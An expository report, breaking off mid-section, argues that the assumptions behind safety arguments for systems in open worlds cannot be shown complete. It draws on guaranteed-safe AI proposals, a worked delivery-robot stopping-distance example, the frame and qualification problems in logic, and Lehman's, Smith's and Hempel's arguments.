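# Why the assumptions behind a safety argument cannot all be listed in an open world

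## Assumption registers and what it would mean for one to be complete

An assumption register is the written list of assumptions that engineers keep with a safety argument. An assumption is a statement about the world or the system that the argument relies on but does not prove, such as that the floor is dry or that the operators have had training. Every argument that a machine is safe relies on some statements of this kind. Other people then have to check them against the world, and they can check only the ones on the list.

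Rushby's lectures *Assurance and Assurance Cases* (2017) divide the case for confidence in a critical system into four claims: the requirements satisfy the customer's intent, the assumptions correctly describe the world, the specification satisfies the requirements given the assumptions, and the implementation satisfies the specification given the assumptions. The last two relate one document to another, so for software a machine can do much of the checking. The claim about assumptions relates a document to the world, and the evidence for it is mostly a record of how people compiled and examined the list. Even if that claim is true, the list can be incomplete, because a set of assumptions can describe the world correctly and still omit something important.

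An assumption register can be flawed because an assumption in it is false or because one is missing. This report is about assumptions missing from the registers of systems that operate among people, weather and other machines.

### World model, specification and verifier

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers of powerful AI systems supply quantitative safety guarantees built from a world model, a specification and a verifier. The world model and specification are mathematical descriptions of, respectively, how the system affects its surroundings and which effects are acceptable. The verifier checks the system against the specification, relative to the world model, and issues a certificate that others can audit. The certificate may be a full proof or an upper bound on the probability of violating the specification.

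The pattern predates the proposal. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2017) describes ordinary formal verification as a procedure that takes a system, an environment and a property, and returns yes or no, usually with a counterexample when the answer is no.

Assumptions enter mainly through the world model, because the certificate holds only relative to it, but also through the specification, which somebody has to trust to capture "harm" fairly. Because the certificate depends on the world model, Dalrymple and colleagues require the model to cover all potential future effects relevant to the specification and, where feasible, to over-approximate them, which means allowing more behaviour than can really occur. They also say it need not be a "complete" model of the world, since the right level of detail depends on the specification and the context of use.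 These two statements are compatible only if somebody can judge which effects are relevant before the model exists, and no theorem helps with that judgement.

They anticipate the objection that the world is too complex to model. They answer partly that a model can include its own uncertainty, which weakens the guarantee accordingly, and partly that every safety strategy relies on beliefs about the world, which a world model at least makes explicit. The second point seems right as a comparison with testing. A million safe test miles support a claim about future miles only if other drivers keep behaving as they did during the test, and the testers may not have written that condition down. But a model makes explicit only the assumptions that the modellers thought to represent, so an auditor can read every line of it and not find an effect that nobody modelled.

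In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) object to the guaranteed-safe proposal, drawing on aviation and nuclear engineering. They divide traditional safety engineering into eight steps and find that the proposal addresses three: describing the environment, writing safety specifications and verifying. It does not explicitly include hazard analysis (the search for circumstances that could lead to harm), checking that the safety requirements deal with every hazard, or the overall safety case, a structured argument that the system is safe enough for a stated use. They acknowledge that Dalrymple and colleagues may take the missing steps as implicit. They report that no modern aircraft accident has come from a failure of verification, and that the failures all trace to the checking of requirements, which may in turn point to problems in the description of the environment.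 If their account is accurate, a stronger verifier would improve a step that was already reliable in aviation.

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds work on the proposal through its Safeguarded AI programme, which has changed a good deal. In early 2024 the plan was to show AI working under mathematical guarantees in domains such as energy networks and clinical trials. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explained that he had stopped the machine-learning strand because general-purpose models were improving faster than he had expected and would probably soon have the needed skills anyway. ARIA later dropped a planned call for applications that control physical processes and turned to cybersecurity. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* gives the budget as £59m and, as of November 2026, lists eight cybersecurity projects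 sharing £22m. In an open call that month, ARIA asked for machine-checked proofs "under clearly stated threat models and assumptions".

ARIA does not say it made the change because world models proved too hard to write. The change nevertheless means that the programme's main demonstrations will concern software and hardware, whose surroundings are probably easier to write down than those of a robot on a hospital ward. Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, still lists physical systems as a later goal in *Safeguarded AI*, the revised programme thesis of May 2026, but the programme ends in 2027. She says that when proofs become easy to produce, "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions". People will have to audit those, and she wants tools that reveal hidden assumptions.

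### A delivery robot and its register

A small example makes the rest easier to follow. A delivery robot travels along a corridor at 2 m/s. When its sensor detects a person ahead, the robot takes 0.3 s to react and then brakes at 2 m/s². During the reaction time it covers 2 × 0.3 = 0.6 m, and while braking it covers 2²/(2 × 2) = 1.0 m, so it stops in 1.6 m. The sensor detects a person at 2.0 m. The robot therefore stops with 0.4 m to spare, and a proof of this takes a few lines. A register for it might read:

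1. The robot never travels faster than 2 m/s.
2. Braking begins within 0.3 s of detection.
3. Braking slows the robot by at least 2 m/s every second.
4. The sensor detects any person ahead at a distance of 2.0 m or more.
5. The program running on the robot is the program that the proof describes.

Now somebody mops the corridor. On the wet floor the robot brakes at only 1 m/s², so its braking distance doubles to 2.0 m and its total stopping distance is 2.6 m. It reaches the person while still moving at about 1.1 m/s. The theorem is still true, because it is a conditional statement that the robot stops in time if the lines hold. But line 3 no longer holds, so the theorem does not apply to this corridor.

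The wet floor makes a listed assumption false, but the register also leaves out an assumption, which is that the person stands still. The robot takes 1.3 s to stop, and somebody walking towards it at 1 m/s covers 1.3 m in that time, so they need to be 2.9 m apart and are only 2.0 m apart. Anyone approaching faster than about 0.3 m/s, which is a slow shuffle, uses up the margin. The robot can therefore hit someone on a dry floor even if all five listed assumptions are true.

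The five lines, though careful, missed the assumption that the person stands still because nobody made it deliberately. It was introduced when the person's position was written, for convenience, as a fixed number, 2.0 m ahead.

### Three senses of "complete"

People who call a register complete can mean quite different things, and they can establish some of them much more easily than others.

A register can be *complete for the proof*, meaning that it contains every premise the proof used. A machine can largely confirm this. Many current projects write their proofs in Lean, a language whose small core program, the kernel, checks each step. In the workflow in *AutoAssumption* (2026), which concerns the automated discovery of algorithms, the user checks what the main theorem depends on and accepts only Lean's standard foundations, with no placeholders for unfinished proofs. *FlashProve-Next*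 (2026), which concerns proofs that a language-model service ran its computation properly, goes further. Alongside 696 audited Lean declarations, it provides a full assumption list with a dependency graph showing which guarantee each assumption supports.

Machine-checked proof can greatly reduce how much a person has to check. In November 2026 Google DeepMind presented a verification of the library that implements the Signal messaging protocol. Libnanews' *Signal* reports about 6.5 million lines of proof that depend on some 26,000 lines of specification and machine description that people must take on trust, or roughly 250 machine-checked lines for each line left to human judgement. The result covers one library compiled for one kind of processor and operating system, and it uses assumptions in place of the low-level cryptographic components. The guarantee covers only what the model of the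 machine includes, so Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol* overstates it by comparing such a proof to a guarantee that a factory turns out exactly the right parts "no matter what else is happening".

A proof checker can list only the premises that someone stated as premises. It would list lines 1 to 4 of the robot's register, but not line 5, which ties the proof to a physical machine, or the assumption that the person is motionless, which sits inside a definition. Careful teams write such assumptions out by hand. *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026) lists the assumptions that the formal specification captures the published standard, that the translation tools carry the code faithfully into Lean, and that other programs call the code as intended. It puts side channels, such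 as secrets leaking through a program's running time, out of scope. The developers compiled this list from their knowledge of the field, not from Lean's output.

A register can also be *complete for the vocabulary*. The vocabulary is the set of objects, variables and events that the world model can mention, and a register is complete in this sense when no relevant fact that the vocabulary can express is missing. For the robot this is achievable. Write $v$ for its speed, $r$ for the reaction time, $a$ for the braking, $d$ for the detection distance and $w$ for the speed at which the person approaches. With all of these steady, the robot comes to rest before contact exactly when

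$$v r + \frac{v^2}{2a} + w\left(r + \frac{v}{a}\right) < d.$$

The condition is both necessary and sufficient, so no further assumption about these five quantities is needed, and anyone can check that. It also shows how much slack the original register had, since line 3 required braking of 2 m/s² when a little over 1.43 m/s² would have been enough for a motionless person.

This is rarely possible in real surroundings. Seshia and colleagues doubt that anyone can even define all the variables that need modelling for a self-driving car in rush-hour traffic. Over-approximation also restricts what the robot can do. If the model lets people approach at any speed up to 1 m/s, the robot can go no faster than about 1.45 m/s. If it also lets people step out of a doorway at any distance, no speed above zero can be shown to be safe. Seshia and colleagues warn that in practice a model that permits too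 much produces so many false alarms that verification becomes useless.

Last, a register is *complete for the world* if it contains every fact that bears on safety, including facts the vocabulary cannot express. Suppose the robot carries a long parcel that sticks out 0.5 m in front of the sensor. The floor is dry, the person stands still, all five lines are true, and the inequality holds with 0.4 m to spare. The parcel still hits the person, because the model treats the robot as a point and ignores the length of its load. Adding a variable for that length makes the register complete for a larger vocabulary, but there may be other facts bearing on safety that the larger vocabulary cannot express either.

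A sixth line such as "nothing else interferes" would make the register complete, because it covers every unlisted factor. But this kind of catch-all assumption does not help, because it gives an inspector nothing specific to check. Philosophers and AI researchers have long called this the qualification problem, the difficulty of listing every exception to an ordinary rule.

Checks during operation help more. Seshia and colleagues want designers to look for assumptions that the system can monitor as it runs, ideally the weakest ones that still guarantee the property. In the vehicle example of Dalrymple and colleagues, monitors trigger a backup action when an assumption of the world model fails. Ammann adds a broader check on whether incoming observations are consistent with the model. This check might well catch the wet floor even if nobody had thought about floors, because the robot would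 slow down less than the model predicts, though the first sign could come during an emergency stop. It would miss the parcel, because speed, braking and detection distance would all look normal until the moment of contact.

### Open worlds, and the people who make the list

Whether the gap between vocabulary and world matters depends on where the system runs. In a closed world, everything relevant is in the vocabulary, and anything not stated to hold is taken not to hold. For example, if a printed railway timetable shows no train at 9:15, travellers conclude that there is none. Seshia and colleagues point out that the classic successes of formal verification, such as device drivers, had a well-defined interface between system and environment, which comes close to a closed world. In an open world, things outside the vocabulary can occur and matter, so if nothing is written about parcels, it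 does not follow that there are none.

Proving software correct does not show that every condition it will meet in use has been listed. Metz, reporting in *Cyber Defence* on start-ups that verify code with AI, says that designers cannot anticipate everything that will go wrong once real people use an application. The claim is believable, but as stated it is only an assertion.

An unknown unknown is a relevant factor that the people making the list have not thought of, so what counts as one depends on who they are. The engineers may never have considered a wet corridor, while the night cleaner knows that the stretch by the loading bay is wet every morning. Her knowledge may be tacit, the kind that specialists use but do not or cannot state. She steers her trolley round that stretch without thinking about it, and if an engineer asked her for a list of hazards, she might well not mention it.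 A fact can therefore be missing from the register although somebody in the building acts on it daily. This is more hopeful than a case where nobody knows the fact, because better questions might bring it out.

### Being complete and being shown complete

A register may be complete even if nobody can show that it is. People who argue that assumptions "cannot all be listed" often fail to separate the claim that a register is incomplete from the claim that nobody can show it is complete. One missing assumption is enough to establish the first claim, as the walking person does for the robot's five-line register. Now suppose that the engineers add lines for the walking person, the parcel and a few other things, and that by luck nothing else in that corridor will ever matter. The register is then complete for its world, but the engineers have no way to prove it. The statement "no factor outside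 our vocabulary matters" is about things for which the model has no symbols, so it cannot be proved within the model. A search that finds nothing new is weak evidence if the searchers share the blind spot.

Rushby uses an old example of Bertrand Russell's in which Alice looks at a clock that reads two. It is two, but the clock stopped exactly twelve hours earlier, so her belief is true but her grounds for it are poor. Similarly, someone may correctly believe that a register is complete but have poor grounds for believing it.

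Rushby considers a safety argument finished when no new evidence would change its conclusion. He also offers what he calls a more realistic version, that "we cannot imagine any" such evidence. This version depends on what people can imagine rather than on what is true of the world, so the engineers who wrote the robot's five lines could have met it in good faith on the day they finished.

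## The frame problem and the unfinished list of exceptions to a rule

The engineers with the five-line register wanted to write down everything that a robot's safe stop relies on. AI researchers had tried something similar decades earlier. They wanted robots to plan by logical deduction, so they had to state in formulas when an action is possible and what it does. An early success was Shakey, a robot that moved toy blocks in a closed environment where nobody had to allow for unexpected disturbances. Formulas of this kind ran into two difficulties, the frame problem and the qualification problem.

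### What an action leaves unchanged, and what can stop it

In 1969, John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes posed the frame problem, which is how to state in logic what an action does without also listing everything it leaves unchanged. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* gives an example with two rules. After somebody paints an object a colour, it has that colour, and after somebody moves an object to a place, it is in that place. Suppose somebody takes a red object in the house, paints it blue and moves it to the garden. We would expect a blue object in the garden, but only its position follows from the two rules, because they leave open whether moving an object changes its colour. The obvious remedy is to add "frame axioms", such as one stating that moving an object doesn't change its colour. With M actions and N properties this takes almost M × N extra formulas, so 30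 actions and 100 properties would need nearly 3,000.

McCarthy (1977), in *Epistemological Problems of Artificial Intelligence*, named the qualification problem, which concerns the things that can stop an action from working. In his example, a person who wants to cross a river in a rowboat needs oars and rowlocks that are unbroken and fit each other. Even if the rule for using a rowboat includes all of this, a reader can still think of another requirement, such as a hull without a hole. McCarthy and Hayes had noticed the same problem with telephoning in 1969. They listed seven things that could stop one person from reaching another, including a torn-out directory page and a misprinted number, and could think of as many more as they wished.

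The standard example is now a potato in a car's tailpipe. It keeps the engine from starting, yet drivers don't check for one. Thielscher's *The Qualification Problem* (2001) argues that this is reasonable, because even a driver who checked could not be sure that no potato was put there while they walked to the front door and sat down. And if "no potato in the tailpipe" were an ordinary precondition, a robot would have to verify it, and rule out every other unlikely obstacle, before concluding that the car will start.

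The qualification problem bears most directly on assumption registers. Each line of a register excludes a way the safe stop could fail, so a missing line is an unlisted qualification. The frame problem matters too, because the model left the person in the corridor standing still without anyone deciding that it should. But a modeller who has chosen a set of properties can check whether each one might change. There is no similar procedure for obstacles, because the vocabulary may have no word for an obstacle.

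Kvarnström and Doherty (2000), in *Tackling the Qualification Problem Using Fluent Dependency Constraints*, split the qualification problem into several difficulties that researchers can tackle separately:

- People may not know all the exceptions. Of the car, they write that however many conditions anyone thinks of, "there will surely always be more".
- Even if people know them all, the exceptions may be so complicated that only a very expressive logic can state them.
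- The description should allow people to add or remove an exception without rewriting the rest.
- Proving that each exception is absent may take too much computation.

They work mainly on how to represent exceptions, and they say most research assumes that someone already has explicit information about at least some of the exceptions to each action.

### A rule that leaves room for exceptions

Thielscher works with toy blocks on a table and a robot with a gripper. In the idealised version, one axiom fixes when a move is possible:

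$$\mathrm{Poss}(\mathrm{Move}(r,u,v,w),s) \equiv u \neq w \wedge v \neq w \wedge \mathrm{Clear}(u,s) \wedge \mathrm{On}(u,v,s) \wedge \mathrm{Clear}(w,s)$$

Robot $r$ can move block $u$ from $v$ to $w$ in situation $s$ exactly when $u$ is on $v$, nothing obstructs $u$ or $w$, and $w$ is neither $u$ nor $v$.

Now a robot called Robbie tries to move block B9 from the table onto block B34 and fails, even though both blocks are clear and every condition on the right-hand side of the axiom is true. Perhaps the block has stuck to the table, the gripper has jammed, or the robot has run short of energy. Whatever the cause, the left-hand side is false, so the observation contradicts the axiom. In ordinary logic every statement follows from a contradiction, so this one failure makes the whole description of the world useless, including the rule about moving blocks.

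The engineers could add "the gripper has not jammed" and "the robot has enough energy", but Thielscher, following McCarthy, holds that it is usually impossible to list every such reason in advance. He adds two general terms to the right-hand side instead:

$$\ldots \wedge \neg\mathrm{Ab}(\mathrm{Movable}(u),s) \wedge \neg\mathrm{Ab}(\mathrm{Functioning}(\text{Gripper-of}(r)),s)$$

"Ab" stands for abnormal. The first term requires that nothing abnormal prevents the block from moving, and the second requires that the gripper works normally. Neither term specifies what the abnormality would be. With these terms in place, Robbie's failure does not create a contradiction. It implies that something was abnormal about the block or the gripper.

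But the new rule is too weak to plan with. To conclude that a move will work, a planner would first have to prove that nothing is abnormal, which was the original difficulty. McCarthy's remedy, circumscription, assumes that no more is abnormal than the known facts require. McCarthy (1984), a draft on formalising common-sense knowledge, applies it to several problems, including the frame problem.

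Circumscription ignores some models, where a model is a way the world could be that makes all the formulas true. In ordinary logic, a conclusion follows if it is true in every model. Under circumscription, a model counts only if no other model removes some of its abnormalities without adding new ones. Suppose the planner knows only that block A is on the table and that A and B are both clear. In some models the gripper has jammed, but in others nothing is abnormal, so only the latter count. Robbie can move A onto B in all of them, so the planner may expect the move to succeed.

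Next, we add the rule that a block glued to the table is abnormal with respect to being movable. The prediction stays the same, since we still have no reason to think that any block is glued. If we then add the fact that A is glued to the table, A is abnormal in every remaining model, and it no longer follows that Robbie can move it.

Classical logic cannot withdraw a conclusion when a fact is added. A new fact only rules out models, and whatever was true in all the models is still true in those that remain. Conclusions therefore only accumulate, a property logicians call monotonicity. Under circumscription, the new fact rules out exactly the models that counted, and others take their place. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, monotonicity makes it impossible to express a rule with an open-ended set of exceptions in classical logic, so researchers developed a family of "non-monotonic"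 formalisms to express such rules.

### Gluing that fails for no reason

Vladimir Lifschitz found in 1987 that minimising abnormality goes wrong when one action creates an obstacle to another. In Thielscher's version, Robbie has some glue. He can glue block A to the table if A is clear and on the table and if nothing is abnormal about the block, the gripper or the glue. At the start, nothing is known to be abnormal. By common sense, Robbie could now either move A onto B or glue it to the table, but he could not move it once he had glued it.

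None of the three conclusions follows. If nothing is abnormal at the start, the gluing works and A is immovable afterwards, which counts as one abnormality. If A is instead immovable at the start for some unknown reason, the attempt to glue it fails and nothing has to be abnormal later. This model also has one abnormality, though a different one, so the technique gives no reason to prefer either model. A faulty gripper or unusable glue at the start would also give a model with one abnormality.

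| The only abnormality in the model | Move A onto B at the start | Glue A to the table at the start | Move A onto B after trying to glue it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A is immovable after the gluing (the expected model) | possible | possible | impossible |
| A is immovable at the start | impossible | impossible | possible |
| The gripper is faulty at the start | impossible | impossible | possible |
| The glue is unusable at the start | possible | impossible | possible |

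A prediction has to be true in every row, and no column reads "possible" in every row. The planner therefore cannot conclude that any action will work, so the robot does nothing. Researchers call the last three rows anomalous models. Hanks and McDermott published a similar result for the frame problem in 1987, known as the Yale shooting problem. In their example, someone with a loaded gun waits a moment and then shoots at a turkey. Minimising change permits a model in which the gun becomes unloaded during the wait and the turkey survives.

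What separates the expected abnormality from the three others, Thielscher argues, is that it has a cause. Gluing a block explains why it will not move, whereas the others come out of the blue. His repair treats abnormalities as properties that actions can change, just as they change a block's position, and records a cause with each. A causal rule then makes gluing produce the abnormality "immovable, because glued". What he assumes away is only the abnormality that nobody has a cause for. One rule assumes that there is none at the start, and another assumes that none arrives later from outside:

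$$\frac{:\ \neg\mathrm{ExogCaused}(\mathrm{Ab}(x,\mathrm{Exog}),s)}{\neg\mathrm{ExogCaused}(\mathrm{Ab}(x,\mathrm{Exog}),s)}$$

This is a rule of default logic, another non-monotonic formalism. The part above the line is a consistency test. One may conclude that no outside cause has made $x$ abnormal in situation $s$ if this is consistent with everything known. Thielscher proves that the glue example now yields a single set of conclusions, which contains all three common-sense predictions.

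The repair also handles known risks. In another example, glue that Robbie exposes to the air may or may not dry out. Because drying has a known cause, the defaults do not rule it out, so the theory no longer implies that Robbie can glue anything after exposing the glue. Thielscher reports that a program built on the theory has controlled real robots.

### The delivery robot under a default rule

Suppose the engineers of the delivery robot adopt this method. Their rule is now that when the sensor detects a person 2.0 m ahead, the robot stops in time unless something about its stopping is abnormal, and by default nothing is. They do not need to finish the list of exceptions to conclude that the robot will stop in time. If they add a rule that a wet floor makes stopping abnormal, that conclusion no longer follows when the cleaner reports a wet floor, and the other rules stay unchanged. Thielscher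 would call the wet floor a weak qualification, meaning that the robot can perform the action but the action does not have its usual effect. His own example is a slippery block that slides out of the gripper.

This required both a rule about wet floors and a report of a wet floor. Without the report, the default still leads to the conclusion that the robot will stop safely. With the long parcel, the rule is missing instead. The delivery order may well record the parcel's length, so the fact is in the robot's database from the start, but nobody has written a rule that connects a parcel's length with stopping in time. The fact therefore contradicts nothing, so the default applies and the robot hits the person.

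After the collision, the theory is still consistent and implies that something about the stopping was abnormal. The abnormality term covers the parcel in that sense, but it does not name the parcel, and nobody reading the rule beforehand would learn from it to measure one. The catch-all line "nothing else interferes" has the same limitation.

In *Causality and the Qualification Problem*, Thielscher (1996) considers an action that fails even though people have excluded every preventing cause they can imagine. He calls such a failure "miraculous" and says it shows that "we have only partial knowledge of the world". His theory permits miraculous failures, so that one of them does not produce a contradiction, but it gives higher priority to assuming them away than to assuming away failures that a listed abnormality could explain. That seems a reasonable policy for a planner, but it is awkward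 for someone writing a safety argument, because the parcel is miraculous in exactly this sense and the theory assumes by default that such things do not happen.

The two kinds of reasoning differ because they serve different purposes. Thielscher wants plans that are reasonable "although they cannot guarantee success", and if a plan for moving toy blocks fails, the planner can try again. A safety argument is largely about the rare cases that a default sets aside. An engineer could instead put the abnormality term into an ordinary proof as a premise, so that the theorem would never need withdrawing. But somebody would have to establish that nothing about the stopping is abnormal in this corridor today, and the formalism doesn't help with that.

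### How much of the problem is solved

One reply is that the frame problem has already been solved. McCarthy (1985) agrees with McDermott that formalising non-monotonic reasoning has "essentially solved" the frame problem proper, and proposes a different name for the more general problem. That was premature, since the Yale shooting problem appeared two years later. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy later reaches much the same conclusion, describing the technical problem as "more-or-less solved", with several solutions adequate for logic-based AI research.

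The reply is right as far as it goes. Anyone who argues that assumptions cannot all be listed because logic cannot say what stays the same is relying on a difficulty that logicians have largely overcome. Thielscher extends this success to part of the qualification problem by showing how to state exceptions so that people can add to them, and how to draw sensible conclusions in the meantime. He leaves open the problem of how much computation this takes, because a standard theorem prover still has to consider and exclude every listed abnormality before assuming that none holds. Better logic also does not remove the first difficulty on Kvarnström and Doherty's list, that people may not know all the exceptions.

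The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a wider form of the frame problem that philosophers took up. Daniel Dennett asked how a creature with many beliefs about the world can keep them roughly accurate as it acts, and Jerry Fodor asked how a robot's program determines which beliefs to re-examine after an action. When a robot lifts a cup out of a cupboard, the room temperature and the teapot's position stay the same, but any spoon in the cup moves too. To know that it has updated everything, the robot would need to know which facts are relevant to its action, and these depend on the task. It matters that there is now a cup to fill if the robot is making tea, and that the shelf under the cup is bare if it is cleaning the cupboard. The designer could write rules for what is relevant in each context, but the robot would then have to recognise the context, and Hubert Dreyfus argued that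 this requires a further judgement of relevance, and so on without end. Fodor claimed that anything could turn out to be relevant, and that no one can set a limit in advance.

One answer to the frame problem, associated with McDermott, is that people also fail to foresee some consequences of their actions, so a robot that sometimes does the same is no worse than they are. Fodor replied that this leaves open where to limit what the robot considers. The answer is even weaker as a defence of a safety argument, because the people who miss consequences are the ones writing the register.

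Another answer is that a robot could consult everything it knows, because computers can search enormous stores of facts very quickly. The Encyclopedia replies that a search engine finds every page about bananas once somebody types "banana", but the puzzle is how anyone works out that bananas matter. Similarly, an engineer could look up the parcel's length instantly, but only after thinking to ask.

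Dreyfus and Michael Wheeler give a more radical answer, denying that skilled behaviour runs on stored sentences. They may be right about people, and perhaps about robots, but this does not help here, because a register is a list of sentences however its writers think. If asked what could go wrong in the corridor, a current language model might well list wet floors and long parcels, even though nobody wrote rules of relevance for it. If so, judging relevance is less of a barrier to machines than Fodor thought. The engineers would have a longer list, but still no proof that it was complete.

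Fodor also argues that most actions leave most things unchanged only given a sensible choice of properties, and that logic alone does not determine that choice. His deliberately silly example is the "fridgeon", which he defines as any particle that exists while his fridge is switched on. Turning off the fridge then changes every particle in the universe, since each one stops being a fridgeon. When engineers record that nothing relevant has changed since the last inspection, they too rely on a choice of properties that somebody made beforehand.

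Logicians have proved that a program can reason usefully from an unfinished list of exceptions and withdraw a conclusion when a listed exception turns up. Philosophers have shown that some obvious ways of specifying relevance lead to a regress or assume what they were supposed to explain, but they have not shown that every method must fail. The claim that anything could be relevant is about what is possible in principle, and it does not imply that much is relevant to a particular machine in a particular building. The sceptics themselves support this point when they say that classical AI succeeded in narrow settings such as chess, where the potentially relevant facts are fixed and known in advance.

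### From logic to a real register

The formal work does support some conclusions about registers. A default conclusion is only as good as the facts and rules that people supplied, in Thielscher's theory as much as in the simpler one it repairs. The absence of a listed exception is also not evidence that no exception exists. Default reasoning assumes that none exists so that a planner can act, and a safety argument that uses a default conclusion has to state that assumption.

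The argument depends on the premise that people usually cannot list every obstacle in advance. None of this work proves that premise, so it does not follow that any given register of assumptions is incomplete. McCarthy supports the premise with cases such as the rowboat, where readers try to think of one more requirement and find that they can. These cases are good evidence that the list of conceivable obstacles has no natural end. They are much weaker evidence that the missing obstacles matter, because a driver can go a lifetime without checking the tailpipe for potatoes and come to no harm. Logic alone gives no estimate of how many relevant assumptions a careful team leaves out, how often one of them fails, or how bad the result is.

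The same formal results apply to a device driver with a well-defined interface, whose list of exceptions may be complete, and to a robot in a hospital corridor, whose list very probably is not. Telling the two cases apart requires looking at how people compile such lists and what later went wrong.

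## Arguments that a program rests on unlimited assumptions

McCarthy argued from cases such as the rowboat, where readers can always think of one more requirement. Other writers have offered general arguments that do not rely on cases. If one of these arguments works, every program that acts in the world rests on more assumptions than anyone can write down.

### Lehman's software uncertainty principle

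In *Rules and Tools for Software Evolution Planning and Management*, Lehman and Ramil (2001) divide programs into types. An S-type program only has to satisfy a formal specification, so any behavior is acceptable in cases the specification doesn't cover. Most compilers are now S-type. An E-type program addresses a real-world problem or activity, and it is acceptable only if the people who depend on it are satisfied with the results. The delivery robot's control program is E-type. Even an S-type component takes on E-type characteristics once it runs inside an E-type system.

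The software uncertainty principle, which dates from the late 1980s, is that the real-world outcome of running an E-type program is "inherently uncertain with the precise area of uncertainty also not knowable". The argument for it runs roughly as follows:

1. The part of the world where the program runs has unboundedly many properties.
2. Any specification leaves some of them out.
3. To leave a property out is to assume that it doesn't matter, so the program rests on infinitely many assumptions.
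4. Any of these can be false, or become false when the world or the program's use changes, and a false assumption can change what the program does.
5. People know only finitely many of the assumptions, so they can never guarantee a satisfactory outcome.

Some assumptions are deliberate, such as limiting an air traffic control system to one region. Others are unconscious, as when the developers of control software for a particle accelerator ignored the pull of the moon. Lehman and Ramil still want developers to record assumptions, estimate which are likely to change and review them regularly. They also want different people to write and validate a program, so that somebody else questions the assumptions.

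Release data from several industrial systems agreed with six of their eight "laws" of software evolution, but those laws concern how programs grow and change. Their support for the uncertainty principle consists of the argument and some examples, without measurements. Lehman (2005), in *The role and impact of assumptions in software development, maintenance and evolution*, calls the gradual invalidation of assumptions an inevitable and "probably dominant" cause of software change. That claim concerns assumptions that were once true, including listed ones.

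### Smith's moon and Hempel's magnets

On 5 October 1960 the American early-warning station at Thule, Greenland, indicated a large Soviet missile attack. The people assessing the threat doubted the warning, partly because the system was new and Khrushchev was in New York. The moon had risen, and its reflection of the radar signals had set off the alarm. Smith (1985) uses this false alarm in *The Limits of Correctness* to argue that even a full proof that the software was correct would have given no reason to expect anyone to discover the problem.

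Smith reasons that a model is useful only because it leaves things out, while a machine acts in the whole world, including the parts its designers left out. A proof of correctness compares a program with a specification, and both use the same model. Smith would therefore call the result "relative consistency" instead of "correctness". Nobody has a theory of how the model relates to the world, and simulations don't test that relationship either, because they run on the model.

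Smith also imagines a buyer writing a contract for a refrigerator. It must stay between 3 and 6 °C, use at most 200 watts, cost less than $100 to make and hold half a cubic metre. A cold plastic bag might meet these terms, and so might a refrigerator that flings projectiles when somebody opens the door. The contract would also have to rule out customers putting a running toaster inside it, turning it upside down or unplugging it. Smith concludes that specifications depend on "myriad unstated and unstatable assumptions". His examples are much better evidence that the assumptions are unstated than that they are unstatable, since he states each one in a few words. At most, the whole collection may be impossible to state.

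The philosopher of science Carl Hempel found the same dependence in physics. *Provisoes* (Hempel, 1988) describes breaking a bar magnet in two and hanging the pieces close together on long threads. The theory of magnetism leads us to expect the pieces to line up, but a strong draught or another magnet nearby would prevent it, and the theory does not rule these out. The prediction needs a proviso, an assumption that no factors are present that could affect the outcome other than those already taken into account. Hempel calls provisos "assumptions of completeness". They require the description to include every factor that affects the result, even those nobody knows about.

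He considers weakening the theory of magnetism so that it predicts only what usually happens. But the theory would then need to include how often draughts disturb magnets, and it doesn't.

### From "infinitely many" to "cannot be listed"

Lehman's argument has a gap between its third step and its conclusion, because one sentence can cover infinitely many facts. For example, "the coefficient of friction is at least 0.15 at every point of the floor" makes a claim about each of infinitely many points. If it is true and the floor is level, the robot with good brakes can slow at about 1.47 m/s², just above the 1.43 m/s² it needs to stop for a motionless person.

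Lehman and Ramil write that the properties of the world are "uncountable", which may just mean "too many to count". One could build a stronger argument on the word's stricter mathematical meaning. A language with a finite alphabet has only countably many sentences, so if the world has uncountably many properties, most of them have no sentence of their own. But one sentence can cover uncountably many things. Most points on a floor have coordinates that no finite description can pick out, yet a single sentence about the floor's friction can cover them all.

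Many omissions are also harmless. The robot's specification leaves out the colour of the walls, which probably doesn't affect how the robot brakes. And the infinitely many assumptions in the third step all have the same form, "this property doesn't matter". The catch-all assumption, that no property outside the specification affects the outcome, has serious faults, but it replaces all these assumptions in one line.

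### A factor outside the vocabulary

A better argument concerns which facts a sentence can be about, not how many facts there are. Suppose two corridors have the same values for the five quantities in the robot's model. In one, the robot is empty and stops in time. In the other, it carries the 0.5 m parcel and hits the person.

Any sentence that mentions only those five quantities has the same truth value in both corridors. A register made up of such sentences therefore either allows the collision or also rules out the empty robot's safe run, even if the register is infinitely long.

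Forbidding both can be sensible. If the engineers required detection at 2.2 m, the robot would stop in time even with this parcel, although nobody had thought about parcels. A margin protects against an unforeseen factor only if the factor's effect is small enough, and a longer parcel would use up the extra distance.

Adding a variable for the length of the load separates these two corridors. Proving that no vocabulary is ever sufficient would require finding a new pair of corridors for each enlarged vocabulary, and no general argument shows that such a pair always exists. The closest substitute is expert judgement. Seshia and colleagues doubt that anyone can define all the variables in rush-hour traffic. Nancy Leveson, a software safety specialist quoted in a blog post by egdaylight, says more flatly that complete discrete mathematical models of complex physical systems "do not exist". Both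 claims are plausible for city streets, but neither has been proved.

Data does not necessarily supply the missing variables. Seshia and colleagues discuss inferring what human drivers are trying to achieve from recordings of how they drive. The accuracy of the result depends partly on features that the designer coded by hand, so with this method someone still has to choose the variables.

### Theorems about being unaware

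Economists have proved a result that might seem to settle the question. *Standard State-Space Models Preclude Unawareness* (Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, 1998) examines whether the usual formal model of knowledge can represent a person who has failed to foresee something. In one example, a man having a house built doesn't foresee that city regulations will forbid his driveway where he wants it. He doesn't know that they forbid it, and it would be absurd to say that he knows he doesn't know.

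The model has a set $\Omega$ of states, each a way the world might be, and an event is a set of states. $K(E)$ is the set of states in which the person knows that $E$ has occurred, $U(E)$ is the set in which the person is unaware of $E$, and $\neg$ means "all the other states". There are three axioms:

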